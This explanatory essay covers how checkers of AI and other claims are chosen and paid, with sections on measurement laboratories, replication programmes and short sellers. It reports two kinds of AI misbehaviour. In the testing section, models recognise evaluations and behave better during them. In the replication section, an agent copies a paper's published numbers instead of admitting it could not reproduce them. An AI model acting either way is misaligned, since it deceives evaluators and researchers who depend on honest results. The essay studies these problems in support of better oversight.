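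### Other ways to choose and pay the checker

Another option is a body like Finra, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Finra is private and gets its money mainly from its members' fees and fines, but the SEC supervises it. A broker that deals with the public normally has to join and can't choose its examiner. A similar body for AI could hire specialists at industry salaries and keep a permanent staff who learn from one inspection to the next.

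An AI body's independence would depend on its board, since the companies it examined would fund it and probably supply some of its directors. It would also need a wide enough remit. Finra and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, partly because he ran it through an investment advisory business outside their jurisdiction. An AI body that could examine only released products would miss what a developer's agents were doing internally.

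The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from the industry and decide which auditor assesses which developer. This design is closer to the Gujarat reform. The proposal leaves testing to private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics.

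The plan's main weakness is that the fees would be voluntary. A developer could stay out because it has something to hide, or might do so to let its competitors pay. Large customers could help by refusing to buy from companies that don't take part, and a law could make membership compulsory. Political pressure could also lead the clearinghouse's staff to give a favoured company a friendly auditor. Assigning auditors by public lottery would prevent that.

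| | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat reform | Researchers, by lottery | Central pool | Engineering colleges, by repeating readings |
| Donor-funded evaluator | Evaluator and developer agree | Donors, with credits from developers | Nobody has a right to |
| Licensed verifier | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Government licensing body |
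| Compulsory insurance | Developer picks its insurer | Developer | Insurer, which pays for its own mistakes |
| Finra-like body | The body sends its own staff | Compulsory member fees | Government regulator |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Voluntary industry fees | Clearinghouse and government |

Judged by the Gujarat result, licensed verifiers look like the weakest design, because they keep the two features that the reform removed. The clearinghouse is the closest to the reform. None of these designs, at least as outlined, includes having someone routinely redo a checker's work unannounced, and the Gujarat experiment can't show whether random assignment would work without that.

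### What a back-check of an AI evaluation would involve

For some evaluations, a back-check would be fairly simple. The developer would keep a copy of the exact model the first evaluator tested, and a second evaluator would repeat a random fifth of the tests without seeing the first results. Repeating a fifth of a project the size of METR's assessment of Anthropic might take one person five or six weeks. The second evaluator would need the same access to the developer's secrets as the first, which developers would probably resist unless a law required it.

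Other evaluations have no equivalent of a pollution reading. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Two honest evaluators could analyse the same Anthropic data and disagree, since METR's own estimate varied widely depending on the method. A back-check could still catch invented data and arithmetic mistakes, but a difference between the two reports wouldn't show that the first evaluator had been lenient.

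Accuracy pay could even do harm in such cases. If an evaluator's bonus depends on agreeing with the back-checker, the safest course is to use the same methods and assumptions, which would make their errors more alike. It would be better to limit bonuses to tests with a definite answer, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer system, and to publish disagreements about the rest.

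Another difficulty is that only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model, whereas Gujarat's lottery had more than 30 audit firms. A lottery among four evaluators would still stop a developer from choosing the most lenient, but the developer could offer all four consulting work, or jobs to their staff. Rules against such offers would therefore matter more than in Gujarat. The lottery would also sometimes assign a cybersecurity specialist to judge a biological risk, unless it drew separately for each subject.

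More honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. If an evaluator finds a developer's safety case inadequate but no regulator can act on the finding, the developer may lose little by carrying on, even if the evaluator was carefully chosen.

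## Measurement and testing laboratories

The engineering colleges in Gujarat could check an auditor's pollution readings because both sides used the same units and instruments made in different places gave nearly the same readings. Otherwise, a gap between two readings would not have shown that the auditor's was wrong. Since the late nineteenth century, governments have paid national laboratories to keep instruments in agreement.

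### Why governments founded them

Electricity made the problem urgent. A household can't tell whether its meter runs fast, and in the 1880s two factories could use different values for the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recounts that American electrical companies often ended up in court for lack of standards. They also had to send instruments abroad to be calibrated against more accurate ones.

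A manufacturer that set up its own standards laboratory would have found it hard to fund, because competitors could have used a well-defined ohm without paying for it. Customers would also have had reason to distrust a unit that one seller controlled.

The German industrialist Werner von Siemens came closest to paying for a measurement laboratory himself. In November 1885 he gave the German state 19,800 square metres of land near Berlin for a laboratory, according to PTB (2008), its present-day successor. SNAC's *Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt (Germany)* adds that he also gave a substantial sum of money. His company made electrical equipment, so he stood to gain more than most from reliable standards. The laboratory still needed a permanent income, and the German parliament voted its first annual budget in March 1887.

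Britain's National Physical Laboratory (1900) and the American National Bureau of Standards (1901), now NIST, followed the German model. Some Americans disliked the idea of the federal government imposing standards on industry, but NIST reports that leading industrialists supported creating the Bureau, mainly to help companies that made electrical instruments. The Bureau's staff grew from 11 to nearly 1,000 by 1922.

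### From the national standard to a shop scale

A measurement is traceable if an unbroken chain of documented calibrations connects it to a recognised standard, with a stated uncertainty at every link. For a grocer's scale, the chain might look like this:

1. The national laboratory establishes the mass of a one-kilogram standard. Since 2019 the definition of the kilogram has rested on the Planck constant, a fixed number in physics, instead of a metal cylinder in France.
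2. A state laboratory compares its own weight with the national standard.
3. A company that services scales has the state laboratory calibrate its test weights.
4. A technician puts a test weight on the grocer's scale and adjusts the reading.

If the errors at each link are independent, the uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With made-up but plausible figures for one kilogram:

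| Link | Uncertainty it adds | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| National standard | 0.03 mg | 0.03 mg |
| State laboratory's weight | 0.4 mg | 0.40 mg |
| Service company's weight | 12 mg | 12.01 mg |
| Shop scale | 1,000 mg | 1,000.07 mg |

Measurement uncertainty grows at every step in the calibration chain, but nearly all of it comes from the last step. A better national standard would not help a grocer, though it could matter to a drug company that weighs out micrograms.

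The chain also spreads the cost. If one national standard serves 50 state laboratories, each laboratory serves 100 companies, and each company looks after 500 scales, the standard supports 2.5 million scales. Laboratories can charge for calibrating a customer's weight, because the benefit goes mostly to that customer. Taxpayers fund much of the research behind the standard, which anyone can use.

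### How laboratories check one another

National laboratories have nobody above them to calibrate their standards, so they check one another. One laboratory measures an object, sends it to the next, and often measures it again at the end in case it changed on the way. The two results, x₁ and x₂, each come with an uncertainty, U₁ and U₂, usually chosen so that the true value should lie within it about 95 percent of the time. The laboratories then calculate

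|x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²).

A score of 1 or less is a pass. Suppose one laboratory finds that a weight is 0.30 milligrams over a kilogram, with an uncertainty of 0.12, and another finds 0.42, with an uncertainty of 0.09. The difference is 0.12 and the combined uncertainty is 0.15, so the score is 0.8 and they pass. If the second laboratory had found 0.60, the score would have been 2.0, a fail, which would mean that at least one of them had made a mistake or claimed too much precision.

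A laboratory is more likely to pass a comparison if it states a larger uncertainty, but customers who need precision will then go elsewhere. National laboratories publish their claimed uncertainties and the results of many of these comparisons, so exaggerating their precision is risky.

Comparing two laboratories' measurements can't detect an error that both share. For more than a century, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept in France. When scientists compared the cylinder with its official copies around 1990, many had drifted from it by about 50 micrograms, and nobody could say whether the copies or the original had changed. Laboratories can now establish the kilogram in two very different ways, by using an electromagnetic balance or by counting the atoms in a silicon sphere, so they are less likely to share an error.

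### Budgets and returns

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the agency's 2026 budget at $1.85 billion, with 2,729 posts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that about $660 million of this is for projects that members of Congress chose, many of them outside NIST. The core measurement work gets $332 million and has 1,188 posts, down from 1,308 in 2025. The president proposed cutting its funding to $285 million for 2027. Germany's laboratory, now called the PTB, employs around 1,800 people, according to PhotonicNet's *Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt*, and has had a budget of more than €200 million in recent years.

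NIST has commissioned many studies of the economic returns on its work. In 2000 Martin, Gallaher and O'Connor, of the research institute RTI, studied NIST's samples of coal and oil with a certified sulphur content, which laboratories use to check their instruments. They estimated benefits of $113 for every dollar spent. A study of similar samples for cholesterol tests, published the same year, estimated about $4.50 per dollar.

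These figures probably overstate the typical return. NIST paid for the studies and had reason to pick projects that had gone well. The researchers also relied partly on asking companies what they would have done without NIST, which is hard to answer accurately. But if the sulphur estimate is right, nine other equally expensive projects could have returned nothing and the ten together would still have returned about $11 per dollar spent. The studies are better evidence that measurement research can pay for itself than of how much it returns on average.

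### Insurers, manufacturers and subscribers

Private funders have also built large testing laboratories, and what these laboratories test has depended on who paid. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers. Because insurers paid for fire damage, they had good reason to want strict tests, but little reason to care whether a lamp was dim or overpriced.

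Manufacturers' fees gradually replaced the insurers' money, and by about 1916 the laboratory could support itself. Manufacturers wanted a label that shops, insurers and building inspectors would accept. Relying on their fees created the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat, but it was less severe because the laboratory tested against written standards, sent inspectors to factories unannounced, and had so many clients that losing one mattered little.

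A testing laboratory could still be deceived. In 1980 the owner of Federal Pacific Electric, a maker of circuit breakers, disclosed that the company had obtained its approvals through deceptive practices. The breakers were already in a great many American homes.

Consumer Reports ranks products instead of passing or failing them, because its subscribers want to know which one to buy. It takes no advertising and buys what it tests from ordinary shops, so manufacturers can't send it a specially prepared sample. These practices give it strong independence of interest, but it can still make mistakes. In January 2007 it reported that most of the infant car seats it had tested failed in crashes at speeds as low as 35 miles an hour. Federal officials found that an outside laboratory had run the side-impact tests at the equivalent of about 70 miles an hour instead of 38, and Consumer Reports withdrew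 the article.

Subscribers could plausibly fund comparisons of everyday chatbots, which testers can buy like any other product. They are unlikely to fund tests of whether chatbots can help people make biological weapons, since each subscriber would gain very little and much of the work would have to stay secret.

### Public bodies that test AI

NIST's tests of face recognition closely resemble its other measurements. The agency has tested commercial products since 2000 and has let developers submit software at any time since 2017. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs the developers don't have, and counts how often it misses a match or matches the wrong person. In 2018 the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches, compared with 4 percent in 2014.

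NIST also published findings that vendors had little reason to look for. In 2019 it tested 189 face recognition programs and found that many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. But developers take part voluntarily, and Amazon, which sold face recognition to police at the time, didn't submit its software for that study.

Testing frontier models takes more staff and cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute gets £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. Its job is to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI, and it tests leading models before release. It also publishes research and lets other evaluators use its testing software for free.

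Like METR, the institute relies on developers' goodwill for this access. It also advises developers on safety, so it may later test protections it helped to design. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

The institute isn't independent of ministers either. It was part of a government department that ceased to exist in 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, who once led a team at OpenAI, would also advise the government's AI taskforce. People with such backgrounds are hard to replace. Being close to ministers helps the institute's findings reach them quickly, but it also makes it harder to publish a finding that embarrasses the government.

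The American equivalent, part of NIST, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do.

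This is good access for a very small organisation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It also reports that the center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. The budget submission had set a target of four published test reports for 2027, or eight with extra money. Unpublished tests can still help a developer fix a fault or warn officials of a threat, but they don't help a hospital or a foreign government decide whether to trust the model.

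In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Supporters say this could bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. According to the budget submission, the center's work is also expected to promote "global adoption of American AI". This gives the center an interest in the result whenever it compares American models with Chinese ones.

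NIST went through a similar dispute in 1953, when it was called the National Bureau of Standards. Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks forced out its director, Allen Astin, after the Bureau found that a battery additive called AD-X2 didn't work. Hundreds of staff threatened to resign, and Weeks gave Astin his job back. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then confirmed the Bureau's result. Astin survived partly because the Bureau had a fifty-year reputation and other laboratories could repeat the test. CAISI has no such reputation, and few outsiders can repeat its tests because few can get the same access to an unreleased model.

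The European Union relies more on law. Stan reports that it appointed a panel of 60 experts in June 2026. The EU's AI Act requires the experts to be independent of AI developers and forbids them to take instructions from anyone, so the panel has the strongest formal independence of these bodies. It has no laboratory, but it advises the EU's AI Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model. The European Commission then decides whether to act on the alert, and can demand access to the model and fine a developer that refuses.

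### Whether AI testing can become measurement

Face recognition suits measurement because the tester already knows whether two photographs show the same person. There is no agreed unit for how dangerous or honest a model is. A model that solves 60 percent of one set of hacking problems isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that solves 30 percent, and the second model could score higher on a different set.

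Unlike a kilogram weight, an AI test also becomes less useful as people keep using it. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2020, was hard for GPT-3, which got 44 percent right. GPT-4 got 86 percent in 2023. Later researchers estimated that about 6 percent of the questions had faults such as a wrong official answer, so the test could hardly distinguish between the best models. Models can also learn the answers from their training data.

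Secret questions help with this. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a NIST programme launched in July 2026 grades models on exclusive data. But outsiders can't check questions they can't see for mistakes. Examination boards have long dealt with this problem by publishing old papers and writing new ones, repeating a few questions so that scores stay comparable. AI testers could do the same, but they would have to keep paying for new questions.

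A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which is a harder problem. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked several models to tell test transcripts from real use, and the best did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 2 percent of tests, and they couldn't correct that figure without knowing how often the model had recognised the test.

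Car testers have faced the same problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be to examine what models do in real use, which requires access to developers' records and protection for users' privacy.

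Supporters of AI testing can reply that other fields also began without standards. Early thermometer makers used dozens of scales, and nobody had a true temperature to compare them with. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to reject bad thermometers without a perfect one, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed much more closely, so he preferred air thermometers.

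This is a good reason to start, but it doesn't guarantee success. Unlike heat, an AI model can behave differently when it is being measured, and its developer can gain by training it to score better. Agreement on electrical units also took almost fifty years, from a British committee in 1861 to an international conference in 1908, while AI developers replace their models every few months. AI testing may end up more like school examinations, which are useful for comparing candidates but have no natural unit.

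Testing bodies could still use the laboratories' comparison test now. Suppose two institutes each give the same model 100 hacking tasks, drawn separately from the same large pool, and it solves 40 for one and 52 for the other. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks is about 10 points for each, or 14 combined, so the score is 12/14, or about 0.9, and their results pass. With 1,000 tasks each and the same percentages, the combined uncertainty would be about 4.4 points and the score 2.7. The institutes would then know that something other than luck caused the difference, such as different instructions to the model or a different limit on its computing time.

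## Replication programmes

National laboratories repeat one another's measurements because governments pay them to. University scientists are also supposed to check one another's results, but their careers depend mostly on new findings. When Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated the work in an AI paper, she could not match its results. A journal rejected her report for lack of novelty, according to The New York Times (2026).

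A scientist who confirms a finding earns little credit because most readers already believed it. One who refutes it may get more attention but can also make enemies, and the original authors may later review that scientist's papers or grant proposals. Editors also have reasons to avoid replications. Klemin (2025) notes in *How the Institute for Replication is Making Social Science More Robust* that a failed replication can discredit a study the journal published, and that somebody then has to mediate between the two sides.

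### Funders who rely on the research

Large replication projects have therefore depended on outside money. In the early 2010s, the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original result in 39 percent of them. In a later project on cancer biology, fewer than half of the results were replicated. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American charity, helped pay for both.

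Other funders have paid because they needed the answers for their own decisions. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a much larger project on the social sciences. According to DARPA's *SCORE* page, the department uses such research to design plans and guide investments. In 2022 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, hired the new Institute for Replication to check studies behind some grants it was considering. Early on, the institute paid researchers $5,000 per study.

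Suppose a charity plans to spend $2 million based on one study. If the study has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and a $5,000 check would catch half of such errors, the check would save the charity $100,000 on average. The charity would pay for the check even if nobody else benefited. Studies that no large funder relies on don't get these checks.

### What SCORE found

SCORE began in 2019 and involved 865 researchers, who sampled 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018. For each replication, a team wrote its plan in advance and sent it to reviewers, including an original author if one agreed. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 274 claims from 164 papers. The teams found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original for 55.1 percent of the claims, or 49.3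 percent of the papers if each paper counts equally.

The effects were also much smaller, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.10 accounts for 1 percent.

Journals' preference for positive results probably explains part of this. The median original study had a sample of 206. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant, so if the true correlation is 0.10, every study that reports a positive result overstates the correlation by more than a third. The replications had a median sample of 545, and SCORE reported them whether or not they succeeded.

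SCORE also tested whether other researchers could get the same results from the original data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises all three tests:

| Test | What the checkers changed | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Nothing | 143 | 54% matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness | The analysis | 100 | 34% of reanalyses gave nearly the same effect, 74% the same conclusion |
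| Replication | The data | 164 | 49% succeeded |

Reproduction ought to be the easiest test, but the researchers could get the data for only 24 percent of the 600 papers they examined. Results matched at least approximately in 91 percent of cases when a paper's authors had shared both data and code, but in only 38 percent when the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. The three tests were only weakly related to one another, so a reproduction can't substitute for a replication.

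### Predictions and costs

DARPA had hoped that machines could learn to predict which claims would replicate, but none of the three automated systems predicted this consistently. Experts did better, with success rates of 76 and 78 percent under two methods. The automated systems came from a programme that began in 2019, so they are weak evidence about current models.

Forecasts this accurate can help a programme decide which papers to replicate, though they can't replace replication. Suppose that 50 of 100 papers won't replicate, and experts judge each paper correctly 77 percent of the time. They will flag 50 papers, about 38 of them correctly. A programme that can afford 50 replications would then find about 38 failures by testing the flagged papers, compared with 25 if it picked papers at random.

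According to the spending database HigherGov, DARPA committed $6.76 million under its main agreement with the Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated the replications. Divided among SCORE's 296 replication attempts, that is about $23,000 each. This estimate is rough because the money also covered reproductions and other work, and a second agreement helped fund the replications. The University of Melbourne's *Major new grant to investigate credibility of social research claims* put the funding for one of the expert-forecasting teams at up to $6.5 million.

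The Center for Open Science's *The SCORE Project* (2019), a call for collaborators, offered replicators training, co-authorship and freedom to publish their own results, as well as money. Few of the 274 replications could have got into a leading journal alone, but together they became a *Nature* paper with 292 co-authors.

### The replication games

The Institute for Replication, which the economist Abel Brodeur founded in late 2021, also offers co-authorship. Traditional funders gave its early proposals zero for novelty, and Open Philanthropy later became one of its main backers. Its best-known events are one-day "replication games", which mostly test reproduction and robustness despite the name. Teams of three to five researchers from the same subfield choose a paper from a short list about three weeks ahead and study its data and code. They work on it together on the day and submit a report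 later. Participants also learn methods they can use in their own research.

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 110 papers, all published in leading journals in 2022 and 2023. More than 85 percent of the claims were reproducible, and 72 percent of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant, in the same direction, under other reasonable analyses. Only three papers lost all their significant results. More experienced teams found more problems, so less experienced ones may have missed some.

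The replication games cost more than they appear to. *PaperRepro* (2026) gives the number of researchers as 347, and Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues report that teams worked an average of 13 days on each paper. Someone, usually a university, paid for most of that time. The institute has still kept growing, and *The Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science by Method and Field* (2026) covers 248 papers and more than 15,000 reanalyses.

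Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, calls the 85 percent a huge jump from the 54 percent that SCORE found for older papers. Most of the apparent improvement may come from data and code sharing rather than more careful analysis. The institute's journals all require authors to share both, and among SCORE's papers with both, 77 percent reproduced precisely and 91 percent at least approximately.

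### Whether AI can do the work

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could reduce the labour of replication. At seven events in 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 288 participants to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a paper, look for coding errors and propose robustness checks. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and "AI-led" teams had to work from ChatGPT's guidance without looking at the paper, data or code themselves.

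| | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The differences in minor errors could be due to chance, but the human-only teams found significantly more major errors than either other group. In the circuit-board experiment, people similarly missed more defects when a robot had searched first.

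The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and the 37 percent figure measures people relaying a chatbot's instructions. Agents that run code themselves do far better. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave two agents 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Opus 4.6 got 93.4 percent of the tasks right, and it got every task right for 78 percent of the papers. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.3-Codex were 62.1 and 36 percent. These results overstate what the agents would achieve on ordinary papers, because nearly all the tasks came from material the researchers had already run successfully three times.

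The other ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised this in all ten cases when they had only the available data and code. When they could also read the published paper, Claude's score fell to 63 percent, because it tended to copy the paper's numbers instead of reporting that it could not reproduce them. Codex's score fell to 90 percent, and then to 60 percent when the instructions also encouraged it to match the paper. A second check is less useful if the checker already knows the first answer, as with the nurses who double-checked medicines.

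In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and text of 180 SCORE papers, but not the original code, so it had to write its own analysis. Where it produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion 80 percent of the time. On 82 papers that people had also reanalysed, it agreed with the original conclusion 95 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the people. This doesn't show that the model was more accurate, because the people were free to choose their own approach and the model may have stayed closer to the paper.

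Each study took five runs capped at $5 each, for a total of at most $25, while Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average of about $365 to reproduce a paper from a top economics journal. The $25 excludes the work of preparing the data and claims, but AI has clearly made the first pass much cheaper. Neither of the newer tests measured how well agents find major coding errors, the task where AI help did worst in 2024. This matters because an agent can reproduce a wrong result perfectly by running the faulty code.

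### Which papers, and what counts as success

SCORE drew its papers at random, but whether anyone replicated them depended on cost and on finding a willing team. Teams completed replications for 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers. Psychology made up 25 percent of the eligible papers and 35 percent of the completed ones. If expensive studies are more or less reliable than cheap ones, the 49 percent replication rate is inaccurate for the social sciences as a whole.

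At the Institute for Replication, most teams chose their own paper, often because of its methods or journal. Fewer than 4 percent chose one because they already had a belief about whether its results would hold. The institute tells teams that their aim is not to overturn the result, because a team could search for an analysis in which the result disappears. Teams would be more tempted to do this if the institute paid them for each error they found.

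What counts as a successful replication is open to dispute. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success and got replication rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. Suppose an original study found a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with a sample of 545 finds 0.15, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.23. The replication succeeds by the usual standard because the interval excludes zero, but fails by the strictest of the 13 measures because the interval also excludes 0.25. The most generous measure pools the old and new data, which favours success because every original result was positive.

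The usual standard suits a reader who wants to know whether an effect exists, but a government deciding whether a programme is worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect. Either way, a single replication doesn't prove the original claim right or wrong. Even if it succeeds, both studies may share the same faulty measure.

### Preventing errors instead

Some of the money might do more good if it were spent before publication. The American Economic Association employs a data editor who checks authors' data and code, at about $750 per article. Across the 12 journals that the institute studied, the share of papers with data and code rose from 59 percent in 2014 to nearly 90 percent in 2021–23. In journals that appointed a data editor during that period, much of the improvement came within a year. Sharing data and code also makes every later check cheaper, which is a strong reason to spend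 limited funds on it.

A data editor can't tell whether a finding was a fluke, because a fluke also reproduces from its own data. Detecting one requires new data. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that authors could also learn to satisfy automated checks instead of improving their analysis.

The US National Institutes of Health plans to offer grants for replicating key ideas and to create a journal for the results. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of its institutes, calls the plans "painfully naïve". He argues that they need expensive, long-term commitments, and that universities won't value replications in hiring just because there are more places to publish them.

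### Replicating claims about AI

Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 80 percent of a set of programming tasks. A reproduction would give the same model the same tasks. A replication would use new tasks of the same kind, and could reveal that the model had simply learned the answers to the original tasks.

Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude and Codex both scored 100 percent on the social science part of CORE-Bench, an existing test of how well AI agents reproduce published research. When the researchers removed titles and authors' names from the same tasks, Claude's score fell to 88.9 percent and Codex's to 76.5 percent. Repeating the original test would not have revealed this drop.

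A replication programme for AI claims, like a back-check of an AI evaluation, would need the exact version of the model that the developer tested. Six versions of ChatGPT were available during the 2024 trial, so repeating it exactly would require OpenAI to have kept them. Replicators would also need the developer's instructions to the model, its tools, the limits on its computing time and the grading rules. Because a model's answers vary, they would have to run each task several times. Running 500 tasks five times each at $2 per run would cost $5,000 in computing. Long tasks for agents could cost many times more.

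Parts of such a programme exist. Since 2018 the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has invited researchers, many of them students, to retest papers from leading AI conferences. In 2025 a Princeton-led team ran nine models on nine benchmarks under the same conditions for about $40,000, as part of its Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Both work best when outsiders can get the code or buy access to the model, so neither can do much to check claims that depend on unreleased systems.

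A defence ministry or hospital group that buys AI is in much the same position as DARPA was with social science. Such a buyer could fund replications of the claims its purchases depend on, publish the results, and require developers to keep the tested version available throughout the contract.

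## Rewards for exposing false claims

A buyer that funds replications has to decide in advance which claims to check. A reward leaves that decision to anyone who suspects that a claim is false, and pays them only if they prove it. Suppose investigating a false claim takes $5,000 worth of work, far more than the claim costs any one person. If someone offers $20,000 for proof, and an investigator sees a 30 percent chance of finding it, the expected reward is $6,000, which is more than the work costs.

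A reward scheme needs someone to pay and a way to settle who is right. It also has to protect the challenger, because the people who made the false claim often retaliate. The main schemes meet these needs in different ways. (A bug bounty is a payment for reporting security faults in software.)

| | Who pays | What settles the matter | What protects the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sale | Investors who bought at too high a price | The share price | The law on opinion and honest evidence |
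| SEC whistleblower award | The offending company, through its penalties | The SEC or a court | Confidentiality and a ban on retaliation |
| False-claims suit | The government, from money it recovers | A court or a settlement | Initial secrecy and a ban on retaliation |
| Bug bounty | The software's makers or sponsors | The makers | A promise not to sue |

### A short sale in numbers

A short seller makes money when a share price falls. Suppose an investigator finds evidence that a company has invented many of its customers, and the company's shares trade at $20. The investigator then takes four steps:

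1. Borrow 100,000 shares for a fee and sell them for $2 million.
2. Publish the evidence and disclose the bet.
3. Buy 100,000 shares three months later, when the price has fallen to $16, for $1.6 million.
4. Return the shares to the lender.

Suppose an investigator borrows and sells 100,000 shares of a company at $20, publishes evidence that the company made a false claim, and buys the shares back three months later at $16. The trade brings in $400,000. If borrowing the shares costs 10 percent a year, three months cost $50,000. Research costs another $150,000, and a 5 percent chance of a $1 million lawsuit adds $50,000 on average, which leaves a profit of $150,000. The price has to fall to $17.50 for the investigator to break even. If it rises to $26 instead, the investigator loses $600,000 on the shares alone, and there is no upper limit to the loss because the price can keep rising.

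An investigator who bets against a company before exposing its fraud profits only because the market price doesn't yet reflect the fraud, much as informed traders do in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. The profit depends on the size of the bet, which may have little to do with how much the public gains from the exposure.

Hindenburg Research, an American firm that made its money by betting against the companies it investigated, reported in May 2022 that the chief executive of Singularity Future Technology was a fugitive from China. Singularity confirmed the following March that he was the subject of an international police notice. Hindenburg's best-known report, in January 2023, accused the Indian conglomerate Adani of fraud, which Adani denied. Adani's companies lost more than $100 billion in market value within weeks, but Hindenburg later said it had earned only about $4 million from the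 bet, before costs. India's market regulator dismissed some of the allegations in September 2025.

By then the firm had closed. Its founder, Nate Anderson, announced the closure in January 2025. He said no particular threat had prompted it, but the work had been intense and had taken over his life. The skills and contacts of such a small firm can disappear when one person stops working.

### How often short sellers are right

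Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Among cases not revealed by the company's own management, employees exposed 17 percent, short sellers 14.5 percent, auditors 10.5 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The figure for short sellers is partly a guess. Because many of them stay hidden, the researchers credited them whenever bets against a company had been unusually high in the three months before the news broke.

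Short sellers have a strong incentive but poor access to evidence, since they usually have to work from public documents. An employee may come across the evidence during ordinary work.

Brendel and Ryans (2021), in *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, followed 351 reports that short sellers published between 1996 and 2018. On average, the target's shares did 17 percentage points worse than expected over about 60 trading days. Later, 25 percent of the targets left the stock exchange, 15 percent restated their accounts and 6 percent faced SEC action over their accounting. The departures from the exchange are weak evidence that the reports were accurate, because similar companies that nobody had targeted also left at a high rate. The SEC actions are better evidence, since almost none of the similar companies faced them.

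*Activist Short Sellers* (2023), an article by the student investment club BSIC, cites a study in which only 30 percent of 159 fraud allegations were confirmed. Some of the others were presumably false, but the SEC investigates only some suspicious companies, and many cases settle without an admission. Short sellers' fraud allegations are therefore probably right more than 30 percent of the time, though nobody knows how much more.

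### The charge of market manipulation

A false report can also be profitable. If the price drops to $16 for three days and then recovers, a short seller who buys back within those three days earns as much as if the drop had lasted, and pays less to borrow the shares. Critics call this tactic "short and distort". In 2020 the legal scholar Joshua Mitts reported that share prices tended to fall and then rebound after pseudonymous articles attacking companies. Defenders of short selling replied that company earnings announcements explained the pattern.

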